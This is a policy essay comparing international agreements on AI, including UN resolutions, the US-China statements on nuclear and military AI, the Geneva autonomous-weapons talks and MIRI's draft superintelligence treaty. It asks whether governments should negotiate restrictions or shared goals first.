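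In November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI that contains both shared goals and restrictions. Most of it concerns goals in fields such as education, health and the environment. Under its restrictions, governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance and, as a rule, should not let it make life-and-death decisions. China supported the text and kept its extensive surveillance systems. The United States did not belong to UNESCO at the time.

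The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. In March, the United States led a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. In July, China led one on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use AI. More than 120 countries co-sponsored each. In the American resolution, the Assembly asks states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but it does not identify any. Both resolutions cover only non-military uses.

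Vague goals do not always unite rivals, and governments lose little by refusing to endorse them. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about sixty governments and organisations, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

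A year later the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did more than eighty other countries and organisations. The declaration calls for wider access to AI, training in its use, and its application in science and public services. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could take both positions because the declaration's commitments are voluntary and it created no body to enforce them.

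### Statements about danger

Of the broad statements on AI, the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 best fits the ordering claim. At a summit in Britain, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories agreed to identify risks together and develop policies in response, but accepted no limits, so the declaration counts as neither a restriction nor an affirmative goal. It resembles the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which identified a danger and left the limits for later.

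Limits on AI did not follow. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This is a restriction in form, but companies made it, and each chooses its own thresholds. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union planned to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, before the Paris summit. China did not join them, and the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

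This series of summits therefore began with danger and moved on to benefits. Shared fear appears to have come first only if the history starts at Bletchley, which came more than four years after the G20 principles and led to no agreed restriction. The nine governments that signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security in November 2026 returned to danger, but their commitments on testing and incident warnings also count as neither restrictions nor shared goals.

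The Council of Europe, which had earlier produced the protocol against cloning, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. Parties must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must assess its risks. They must also consider whether any uses need a moratorium or a ban, but the treaty imposes none. It consists mostly of duties that are neither restrictions nor shared goals. The treaty excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and leaves them some choice about how to apply it to companies. The United States, Britain and the European Union have signed it, but China has not.

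The European Union has gone much further in its own law. Its AI Act bans several uses, including social scoring, and those bans took effect in February 2025, before most of the act's other duties. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that in 2026 the EU postponed the act's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months. The bans thus came first, but the act also creates common rules for a single market, and EU members, unlike rival powers, share a legislature and a court that can enforce those rules.

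### Human control of nuclear weapons

President Biden and President Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to both governments' accounts, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first restriction on AI that the United States and China had both accepted to guard against a grave risk. It was one sentence in each account, with no treaty or means of verification.

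The statement was partly meant to steady relations between the two countries. In The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), the national security adviser described Biden's efforts to keep their competition from turning into conflict. The statement required almost no change in policy, since the United States already kept humans involved in nuclear decisions.

The sentence also leaves open how much a human decision may depend on AI. Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles and recommends a response, and a president has ten minutes to decide. A human still controls the decision to launch but has little chance to check the report. A stronger restriction would have to cover warning systems too. Governments would find that harder to accept, because AI may improve those systems, and harder to verify, because each government keeps its software secret.

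### The channel for AI incidents

American and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Presidents Trump and Xi restarted the effort in Beijing in May 2026 by agreeing to launch a dialogue between their governments, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two sides had just held a dialogue as Xi arrived in Washington that September, even though Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

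The visit produced matching official texts. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | United States, 25 September | China, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

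"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term, but this was not in the Chinese text. The difference matters little for a communication channel but would matter more in a restriction, because each side would need to know exactly which systems were covered.

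The quoted sentences do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) says the Chinese statement is one page long and gives little detail. Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the AI dialogue and channel alongside trade, drug enforcement and two pandas for Atlanta's zoo. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

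Like the 1963 hotline, the channel is neither a restriction nor a goal, but it could prevent a disaster. A Tsinghua University scholar, whose views are summarised in AI Safety in China, warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. The scholar calls a sweeping framework between the two countries "unrealistic" and recommends narrow subjects where both clearly share a risk, including communication about incidents. This advice is close to the ordering claim, but most of the examples are information exchanges and joint exercises, which restrict nobody.

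### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific economic summit. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

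Bessent's account is much weaker evidence than the September texts, because it is one official's description of what both leaders accepted. It also contains two different rules. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

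The first rule covers a single drone attacking a single vehicle. The second may not, since few armies would call that a major action. "Involved" is also ambiguous. An officer might approve each target, approve a whole operation in advance, or monitor an attack with the power to stop it. If a system generates 600 targets in an hour and one officer reviews them all in that time, the officer has six seconds for each. A government could call that human involvement even though the officer has little time to exercise judgement.

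The effect of the understanding would depend on existing policy. A Pentagon directive already requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons. In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump ordered an update of that directive within 90 days. Tanner and colleagues report that, in the same memorandum, he ordered officials to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. An understanding with China would have some depth if it stopped the Pentagon from loosening its rules, but very little if it only described them.

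Trump also spoke against global rules for AI at the Shenzhen summit. That is compatible with an understanding between two leaders, which gives no other government a say and creates no institution. A similar preference may explain why the United States and China did not sign a declaration on the responsible military use of AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026, where 35 of the 85 countries present did. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* argues that Washington feared losing its lead and did not want to write rules with China in multilateral forums. If that is right, the obstacle in Spain was partly the forum, and two rivals may privately accept a principle that they will not sign alongside many other countries.

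### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running effort to restrict AI concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework convention with protocols on particular weapons, including rules on land mines and a ban on blinding lasers. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, covered the regulation of autonomous weapons in its yearbook in 2014 and in every edition since 2017.

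In 2019 the convention's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, ten of which an expert group had drafted in August 2018. The principles state that the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for using them, and that peaceful uses of the technology should not be hampered. Like Article III of the Outer Space Treaty, they restate existing law, so they count as neither a restriction nor a goal. If human responsibility counted as a new restriction, the experts' draft would precede the G20 principles by ten months. This is the best argument that restrictions came first in AI, but it depends on treating a duty to remain responsible as a duty to refrain from something.

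By 2026 most governments wanted more action on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on them on 29 October. Fewer supported a treaty. Midway through the convention's review conference in Geneva in November, 98 states backed a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

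The proposals became less demanding as the conference went on. The American proposal and the two-year period in the table come from The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

| Proposal | Time allowed | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, October 2026 | A draft protocol in 2027, after 25 days of talks | Binding |
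| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair, 23 October | A draft protocol by 2028, after 15 days of talks in each of two years | Binding |
| United States | Five years | Non-binding |
| Decision adopted on 21 November | Two years | Undecided |

On 21 November, after an all-night session, governments agreed for the first time to draft rules on autonomous weapons, but they did not agree that the rules would bind them. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, fairly describes the result as a mandate to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presents the same decision as progress, which is also fair.

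Accounts differ on who was responsible. The Guardian emphasised Russian objections, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States. Bessent had described the Shenzhen understanding only the day before, so one American official was praising a rule on human involvement in military action at about the same time as American diplomats were resisting a commitment to write a binding one.

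The convention's procedure made failure more likely. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) lists 128 member states, and any of them can block a decision. Even if each state independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance of all 128 accepting it would be about 28 per cent. Under majority voting, a treaty's supporters would probably have won. They could still negotiate one elsewhere, as supporters of the Mine Ban Treaty did, but probably without the countries whose weapons worry them most.

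This failure might not refute the ordering claim if autonomous weapons are not a grave risk by this test's definition. A drone that kills the wrong person is a smaller tragedy than a pandemic or a nuclear war. But large numbers of autonomous weapons could attack a city or start a war by mistake, and many governments argue for a treaty on those grounds. The simpler explanation for the failure is that armies expect to gain far more from autonomous weapons than from letting a computer launch nuclear missiles.

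### Comparing the two tracks

The table lists the main texts by date. The third column shows whether the United States and China both joined.

| Date | Text | Both rivals? | Coding | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | G20 principles | Yes | Affirmative goal | Nothing specific |
| November 2021 | UNESCO recommendation | China only | Tie | To avoid some uses, without enforcement |
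| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Neither | Joint study of risks |
| March and July 2024 | General Assembly resolutions | Yes | Affirmative goals | Nothing specific |
| May 2024 | Council of Europe convention | United States only | Neither | To protect rights and assess risks, with exemptions |
| November 2024 | Lima statement on nuclear weapons | Yes | Restriction | To continue existing policy |
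| February 2025 | Paris statement | China only | Affirmative goal | Nothing specific |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Yes | Affirmative goal | Voluntary cooperation |
| September 2026 | Incident channel | Yes | Neither | To set up a means of contact |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen understanding | Yes, by the American account | Restriction | Unclear |
| November 2026 | Geneva decision | Yes | Neither | To draft rules |

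The first goal that both rivals supported came 65 months before their first restriction against a grave risk. On dates alone, the AI case contradicts the ordering claim. The breadth of support also counts against the claim, since dozens of countries or the whole General Assembly supported the goals, while the Lima and Shenzhen restrictions involved two countries.

The two tracks differ less in depth. Washington signed the New Delhi Declaration while rejecting global governance, and accepted the Lima statement while keeping its existing nuclear policy. The Lima statement is more precise, because an observer who learned that a computer could launch missiles by itself would know that the statement no longer held. Nobody could identify a similar breach of a promise to spread the benefits of AI. But this precision is useful only if someone can check compliance, and the Lima statement does not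 provide for inspectors.

A defender of the ordering claim could reply that goals this vague should not count, because governments could sign them without settling any disagreement. But the Lima statement, a restriction, also settled no disagreement, so it would not count either. The two rivals would then share no agreement on goals or restrictions, and there would be no order to explain.

### What governments asked the UN for

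The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives more direct evidence of what governments want. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

The organisers spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and civil society, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online reports that governments were "the only stakeholder group to place capacity-building first", while most of the other groups ranked safety first.

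This result counts against the ordering claim, which is about states, because governments were the only group that put capacity-building, an affirmative goal, ahead of safety. The result also helps explain why the claim seems more obvious to campaigners than the record justifies. The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines belong to the kinds of group that ranked safety first.

The unequal distribution of AI gives most governments a good reason for their choice. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN's new scientific panel, which found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. All other countries share the remaining tenth. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes how this leaves countries choosing between proprietary American systems and Chinese models that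 anyone can download, with most depending on technology they do not fully control. A ban on dangerous frontier models would require little of these countries, but it would not give them any of the technology they lack.

However, a ranking of priorities does not show what states can agree on. Suppose seven of ten governments rank capacity-building first, safety second and transparency third, while the other three rank safety first, transparency second and capacity-building third.

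| | Capacity-building | Safety | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Average rank | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Last choices | 3 | 0 | 7 |

Capacity-building received the most first choices and the best average rank, but no government ranked safety last. If all ten governments had to agree, safety might be the easier subject. The three that ranked capacity-building last might be the rich countries that would have to pay for it. The consultation therefore refutes the idea that governments care most about danger, but it doesn't show whether they would find safety easier to agree on.

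"Safety" also covers more than restrictions. It includes testing, standards and research, which a government can support while opposing every red line.

The dialogue offers a little evidence on agreement. Secretary-General Guterres gave it four priorities, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, then identified four areas of emerging convergence, which did not include red lines. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises these areas as AI's promise for development, the need to close divides in access and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for international cooperation.

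The co-chairs' summary is their own reading of two days of speeches, and states did not negotiate its wording. Tanner and colleagues report that some experts at a private meeting later in July saw growing agreement on AI risks, partly because two major scientific reports had described similar ones. Others at the meeting thought the UN discussion had remained abstract. The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the Assembly has not yet given the dialogue a mandate to continue after that.

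### Rival projects for cooperation

When governments turn broad aims into organisations, money and supply chains, the United States and China lead separate projects.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit. A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. Asia Times mentions partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, which matches that total if it leaves out China. Chinese officials plan to base the organisation in Shanghai and present it as a way for countries to innovate together. An agreement to found an international organisation is usually a treaty. If this one is, AI already has its first binding affirmative goal but no binding restriction against a grave risk, though the United States takes no part in the agreement.

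The American project, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing supplies of semiconductors, AI and critical minerals. Ten partners joined around its second summit in June 2026, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, bringing the total to 24. At that summit the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The State Department has since offered three grants of between $1 million and $50 million each. They would fund a system that tracks and speeds up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a trial in Panama.

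Both projects pursue affirmative goals, and a country might benefit from either. China and the United States also use them to compete. China offers poorer countries an alternative to American technology, and the United States wants supply chains that do not depend on China. Each has reason to worry about the influence the other gains from its project, as Grieco's account of relative gains would predict. They can both approve of wider access to AI and still oppose each other's way of providing it.

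This division is the best evidence in the AI record for the ordering claim. The two governments pursue their goals through separate organisations but discuss restrictions with each other. Accounting for cost makes the comparison less favourable.

| | Costs the rivals little | Costs the rivals much |
|---|---|---|
| **Affirmative goal** | G20 principles, General Assembly resolutions, New Delhi Declaration: joint agreement | Shared institutions and supply chains: separate projects |
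| **Restriction** | Human control of nuclear launches: joint agreement | Binding rules on autonomous weapons: no agreement |

In this table, whether states agreed is more closely related to how much they would have to give up than to the purpose of the agreement. But the table has few cases, and the judgements of what states would give up were made with the outcomes already known. The United States and China have not seriously tried to build a joint organisation for sharing AI, so nobody knows whether an attempt would fail as the weapons talks have.

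Some proposals would combine the two tracks. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) recommends a single framework with annexes that governments would negotiate. The framework would set common methods for evaluating frontier models, link governance to fair access to AI, and make national rules compatible. Governments that ranked capacity-building first would have a reason to join, as states without nuclear weapons had with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a dispute over access could delay the part on risks, as one has in the Pandemic Agreement.

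### The G20 summit in Miami

G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, seven and a half years after the group adopted its AI principles. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports a White House official as saying that the United States, the host, would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The technology theme in *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (Global Governance Media, 2026), a guide to the meeting, is "super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone".

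Any joint text on AI is therefore likely to set another broad goal. A restriction is more likely to come from a separate meeting between Trump and Xi, who said in September that they intended to attend each other's summits. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said that the United States had hollowed out the G20's own agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for that meeting.

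## Which to negotiate first

Governments have limited time and goodwill for negotiation, so a diplomat who wants both a restriction and a shared goal may have to choose which to pursue first. The order of past agreements does not settle that choice, because the easiest agreement to reach may not do the most good.

### Permanent losses and delayed gains

The main argument for starting with restrictions is that some disasters are permanent, while a late benefit is usually still worth having. Suppose ordinary life is worth 100 in each of two periods, and a joint project to develop a technology adds 20 in each period it runs. Without a restriction, there is a 25 per cent chance that a catastrophe at the end of the first period will reduce the value of the second to zero. The restriction removes that risk, but negotiators can reach only one agreement at the start of each period.

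| What negotiators agree on first | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | 100 | 120 | 220 |
| Joint project | 120 | 90 | 210 |
| Restriction, if waiting kills the project for good | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Starting with the restriction is better only if postponing the project loses little more than the 20 it would have added in the first period. If waiting also eliminates half of the later gain, the two orders tie at 210. If waiting eliminates all of that gain, the project should come first.

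A longer future strengthens the case for negotiating restrictions first, but only if the shared project can still go ahead after the wait. With the figures above, the restriction should come first if the risk is more than about 17 per cent. If the second period were ten times as long, a risk of 2 per cent would be enough. But if waiting ended the project permanently, the risk would have to exceed 18 per cent even with the longer future, because the lost benefits would grow too.

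The example also assumes that the talks succeed. If talks on the restriction fail, the first period has neither agreement. So if the project is certain to be agreed, starting with the restriction is better only when its chance of success is above two in three.

Some evidence suggests that shared goals survive delay. Governments adopted detailed rules for sharing the benefits of genetic resources ten years after they adopted controls on modified organisms. But a later agreement does not help patients who died waiting for a medicine. Evidence that postponed projects rarely revive, or that early bans barely reduce the danger, would count against starting with restrictions.

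### Ord's three phases

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a similar order for humanity as a whole. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the proposal at length. Humanity should first reach existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a dystopia from which nobody can recover. Humanity would then spend a period called the Long Reflection working out what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards set about achieving its potential.

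Ord's arithmetic shows why one successful ban would not be enough. If the risk stayed at 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If it instead started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth of its value each century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 90 per cent. Security therefore depends on institutions that keep reducing the risk.

Ord also thinks that delay loses very little. *The Precipice* estimates that about one part in five billion of the galaxies within humanity's reach moves permanently beyond it each year. By that measure, waiting a century would lose about one part in 50 million. But governments answer to people who are alive now, and many of them would not live to see the end of such a delay.

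Ord's three phases do not set the order in which to negotiate treaties. A programme to build vaccine factories in poor countries is an affirmative goal, but it could belong to the first phase because it would make a pandemic less dangerous. Ord's order would be mistaken if reflection could not wait. This would be so if the institutions that made humanity safe also fixed who would govern it, because the later discussion of what future to choose would then have little effect.

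### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed prevention-first treaty drafted for advanced AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the technology's dangers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles, with precedents for each.

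Article I prohibits members from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It also prohibits activities that materially advance towards such a system, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. The main limits are much stricter than current practice:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
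| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Training a new model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Controlled or prohibited |

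The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is 100 to 1,000 times lower than the threshold Sundeep Waslekar suggested for high-risk models. According to MIRI's *Summary*, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s running at full speed would take two years to reach the ceiling, but only about a week to reach the level at which monitoring begins.

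The limits on research are the most controversial part of the draft. Scher and colleagues say such limits are normally a bad idea but are necessary here, because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the ceiling would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today.

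To verify compliance, members would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and let inspectors check how the chips were being used. They would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The United States and China would form the executive council, each with a veto, and would continue to use their own intelligence agencies to check on each other. Members could impose sanctions on a state or company that tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, launch cyber or military attacks on its facilities.

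A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Even after leaving, it could face attack if there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. The agreement has no end date, but members could lift the limits once researchers had shown over several years that they could make AI systems do what people intend.

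The draft would let members keep using existing AI and let developers build specialised systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis, and it would encourage other countries to join by offering access to AI infrastructure. But its restrictions would require larger changes from governments than almost any past treaty has. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up useful capabilities and the American lead, and create powers that governments could abuse.

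They also accept that the political will for it does not exist, and propose reaching it in stages. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs, before negotiating verifiable limits. The incident channel the two governments agreed to create in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. Even a design that puts prevention first therefore begins with measures that require little of governments.

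*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, points out that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner too. A government that believed this would see no gain in racing to build superintelligence. A reliable way to control superintelligence would remove the main reason for the draft agreement, and discovering a large training run that inspectors had missed for years would show that the agreement's verification did not work.

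### Cooperation as a source of trust

In *A Working Peace System* (1943), the Romanian-born British scholar David Mitrany proposed that governments set up international agencies for practical tasks, such as running railways or controlling disease, and give each agency only the powers its task required. As people came to depend on these services, they would have less reason to fight. This theory, known as functionalism, implies that agreements on useful work should come first because they create the trust that security agreements need. *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (Rosenboim, 2013) shows that Mitrany was also interested in private cooperation across borders.

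The political scientist Ernst Haas revised the theory in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community. He argued that cooperation in one important industry tends to spread to others, a process called spillover. For example, once six countries shared a market for coal and steel, differences in their transport charges distorted it. Companies and unions that benefited from the market then had reason to ask for common transport rules, and officials of the new institutions had reason to propose them. Withdrawing became harder at each step. Niemann and Schmitter (2009) explain that Mitrany emphasised popular support, while Haas's followers paid more attention to elites, organised interests and the influence of the institutions.

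Europe provides the best evidence for spillover. In 1957, the members of the European Coal and Steel Community agreed to create a general common market and an atomic energy community. According to an article on the international relations site E-IR, the later single market was vulnerable to swings in national currencies, which led to demands for a common currency and helped produce the euro. Outside Europe, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments created in 1956 to promote nuclear energy, later inspected compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

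But spillover did not extend to defence, where it matters most to the goals-first argument. In 1952 the same six countries signed a treaty for a common European army, but the French parliament rejected it in 1954. France also boycotted the European Community's main decision-making meetings for about six months in 1965–66. By the mid-1970s Haas had described theories of regional integration as obsolescent, though the political scientist Rosamond argues that his work is richer than the usual criticism of spillover suggests.

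The order of events in Europe also fits the theory poorly. Western governments had founded NATO in 1949, two years before the coal and steel treaty, so a military alliance already protected most of the treaty's six members. The French proposal for the coal and steel community aimed to make war between France and Germany "materially impossible" by placing the industries that made weapons under common control. Europe therefore shows that cooperation can spread among states that already have some security, but not that it can provide security for rivals who have none.

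A better test would compare dates across many pairs of rivals. If technical cooperation usually grew after their security relations improved and shrank when those relations worsened, trust would be more a cause of cooperation than a result of it. Fuhrmann's results on civilian nuclear assistance suggest that cooperation can also spread dangerous skills.

### Large shared gains

The engineer Eric Drexler offers another reason to begin with benefits. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he asked what would happen to conflict if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. A later article with the same title measures the value of resources on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling is worth the same amount.

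Suppose state A now has half of the world's resources. It can accept half of the new total, or it can try to seize 90 per cent of it and end up no better off than today if it fails.

| Growth in total resources | A's gain from an equal split | A's gain from 90 per cent | Chance of success needed to make seizure worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | 41% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 92% |

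Increasing its share from half to 90 per cent is worth about 0.59 to A in both cases, but with thousandfold growth, A would risk a much larger gain to get it. If a failed attempt also started a destructive war, A would need an even better chance of success.

The article accepts that this does not resolve conflicts over status or the desire for power over others. A later overview, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, adds that abundance gives states a reason to cooperate but does not make them secure. They would still need effective defences and ways to verify each other's intentions. The argument therefore favours discussing shared gains early, but it does not remove the need for restrictions.

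Drexler's prediction would be much weaker if the governments that expected the most from a technology also competed hardest for it. AI already provides some evidence of this, since the United States and China both expect enormous benefits from it and have set up rival projects to pursue them. But they may not yet expect anything like a thousandfold increase, so the prediction has not been fully tested.

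### Survival and the quality of the future

The philosopher William MacAskill argues that people who care about the long-term future should pay as much attention to how good it is as to whether humanity survives. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) treats the expected value of the future as the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the value of the future if it does.

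*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) gives an example in which the chance of survival is 80 per cent and a future with survival would be 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the best feasible future's value. Removing every risk to survival would raise it by 2 percentage points, to 10 per cent, while making the future as good as possible without changing the risk would raise it by 72 points, to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large.

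MacAskill considers tractability the strongest objection, because nobody knows how much present efforts can improve the distant future. In the example, solving 1 per cent of the survival problem would be worth as much as solving about 0.03 per cent of the problem of a mediocre future. A treaty might make that much progress on survival but have no effect on how mediocre the future is.

This argument supports negotiating a common vision first less strongly than it may seem to. MacAskill thinks people have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to a particular one today would be a great mistake. The essay recommends aiming for "viatopia", a condition in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and many options remain open. Forethought's full series, *Better Futures*, discusses explicitly temporary commitments as a way to keep options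 open. This gives negotiators a reason to put expiry dates on both restrictions and goals.

The case would weaken if societies reliably corrected their early choices. Early agreements would then have little lasting influence on the quality of the future, while a catastrophe would still be permanent.

### When to combine them

Negotiating restrictions and shared goals together (issue linkage) works better when states that would lose from a restriction refuse to accept it alone but want a benefit that others can withhold. It can also protect those states from broken promises. Suppose a state loses 3 units of benefit by accepting a restriction and gains 5 from a promised technology. If it has to act first, it should agree only if the chance of receiving the technology is above 60 per cent. If both sides deliver in five equal stages, the state risks only 0.6 units at each stage and can stop if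 the other side does.

Combining a restriction with a shared goal in one agreement is a mistake when the restriction could probably succeed alone. Suppose the restriction is worth 100 and the shared goal 20, and their separate chances of adoption are 60 and 40 per cent. Negotiating them separately is then worth 68 on average, and a package worth 120 would need about a 57 per cent chance of adoption to match that. If the restriction had only a 10 per cent chance alone, the package would need a 15 per cent chance.

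A narrow ban should therefore be negotiated separately when it requires few states to give up much, the danger is urgent, and states can already check compliance. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban made compliance checkable by leaving out underground tests. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons may be similar, although it is harder to check. Linking it to access to computer chips would give any country unhappy about chips a reason to block it. But the cloning talks show that a narrow ban can fail when some states see it as approval of whatever it leaves out.

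The choice also affects who should take part in the negotiations. In a February 2026 comment, Chatham House argued that large AI summits have too many agendas, and that interested parties should develop solutions in smaller settings and use major gatherings to expand them. This approach suits a narrow ban better than a package that exchanges restraint for benefits, because countries will distrust such a package if they had no part in setting its terms.

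Negotiating restrictions and shared goals together would seem unwise if packages regularly stalled over benefits when their restrictions had enough support to pass alone. If narrow bans regularly failed to attract the states whose restraint mattered most, the case for negotiating restrictions separately would be weaker.

### Preparing for a crisis

All of these strategies assume that governments are willing to negotiate. In a Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt this. They argue that the United States has no incentive to restrict its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models. Rapid progress may therefore become possible only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging.

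The paper compares three crises. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks. After the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017, governments strengthened their national cybersecurity agencies. COVID-19 was a far greater human disaster, but it led to few lasting international rules or institutions, because governments disputed its origins, blamed each other and competed for vaccines. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules when its cause is clear, it harms all major powers equally, and trusted experts and institutions are already in place.

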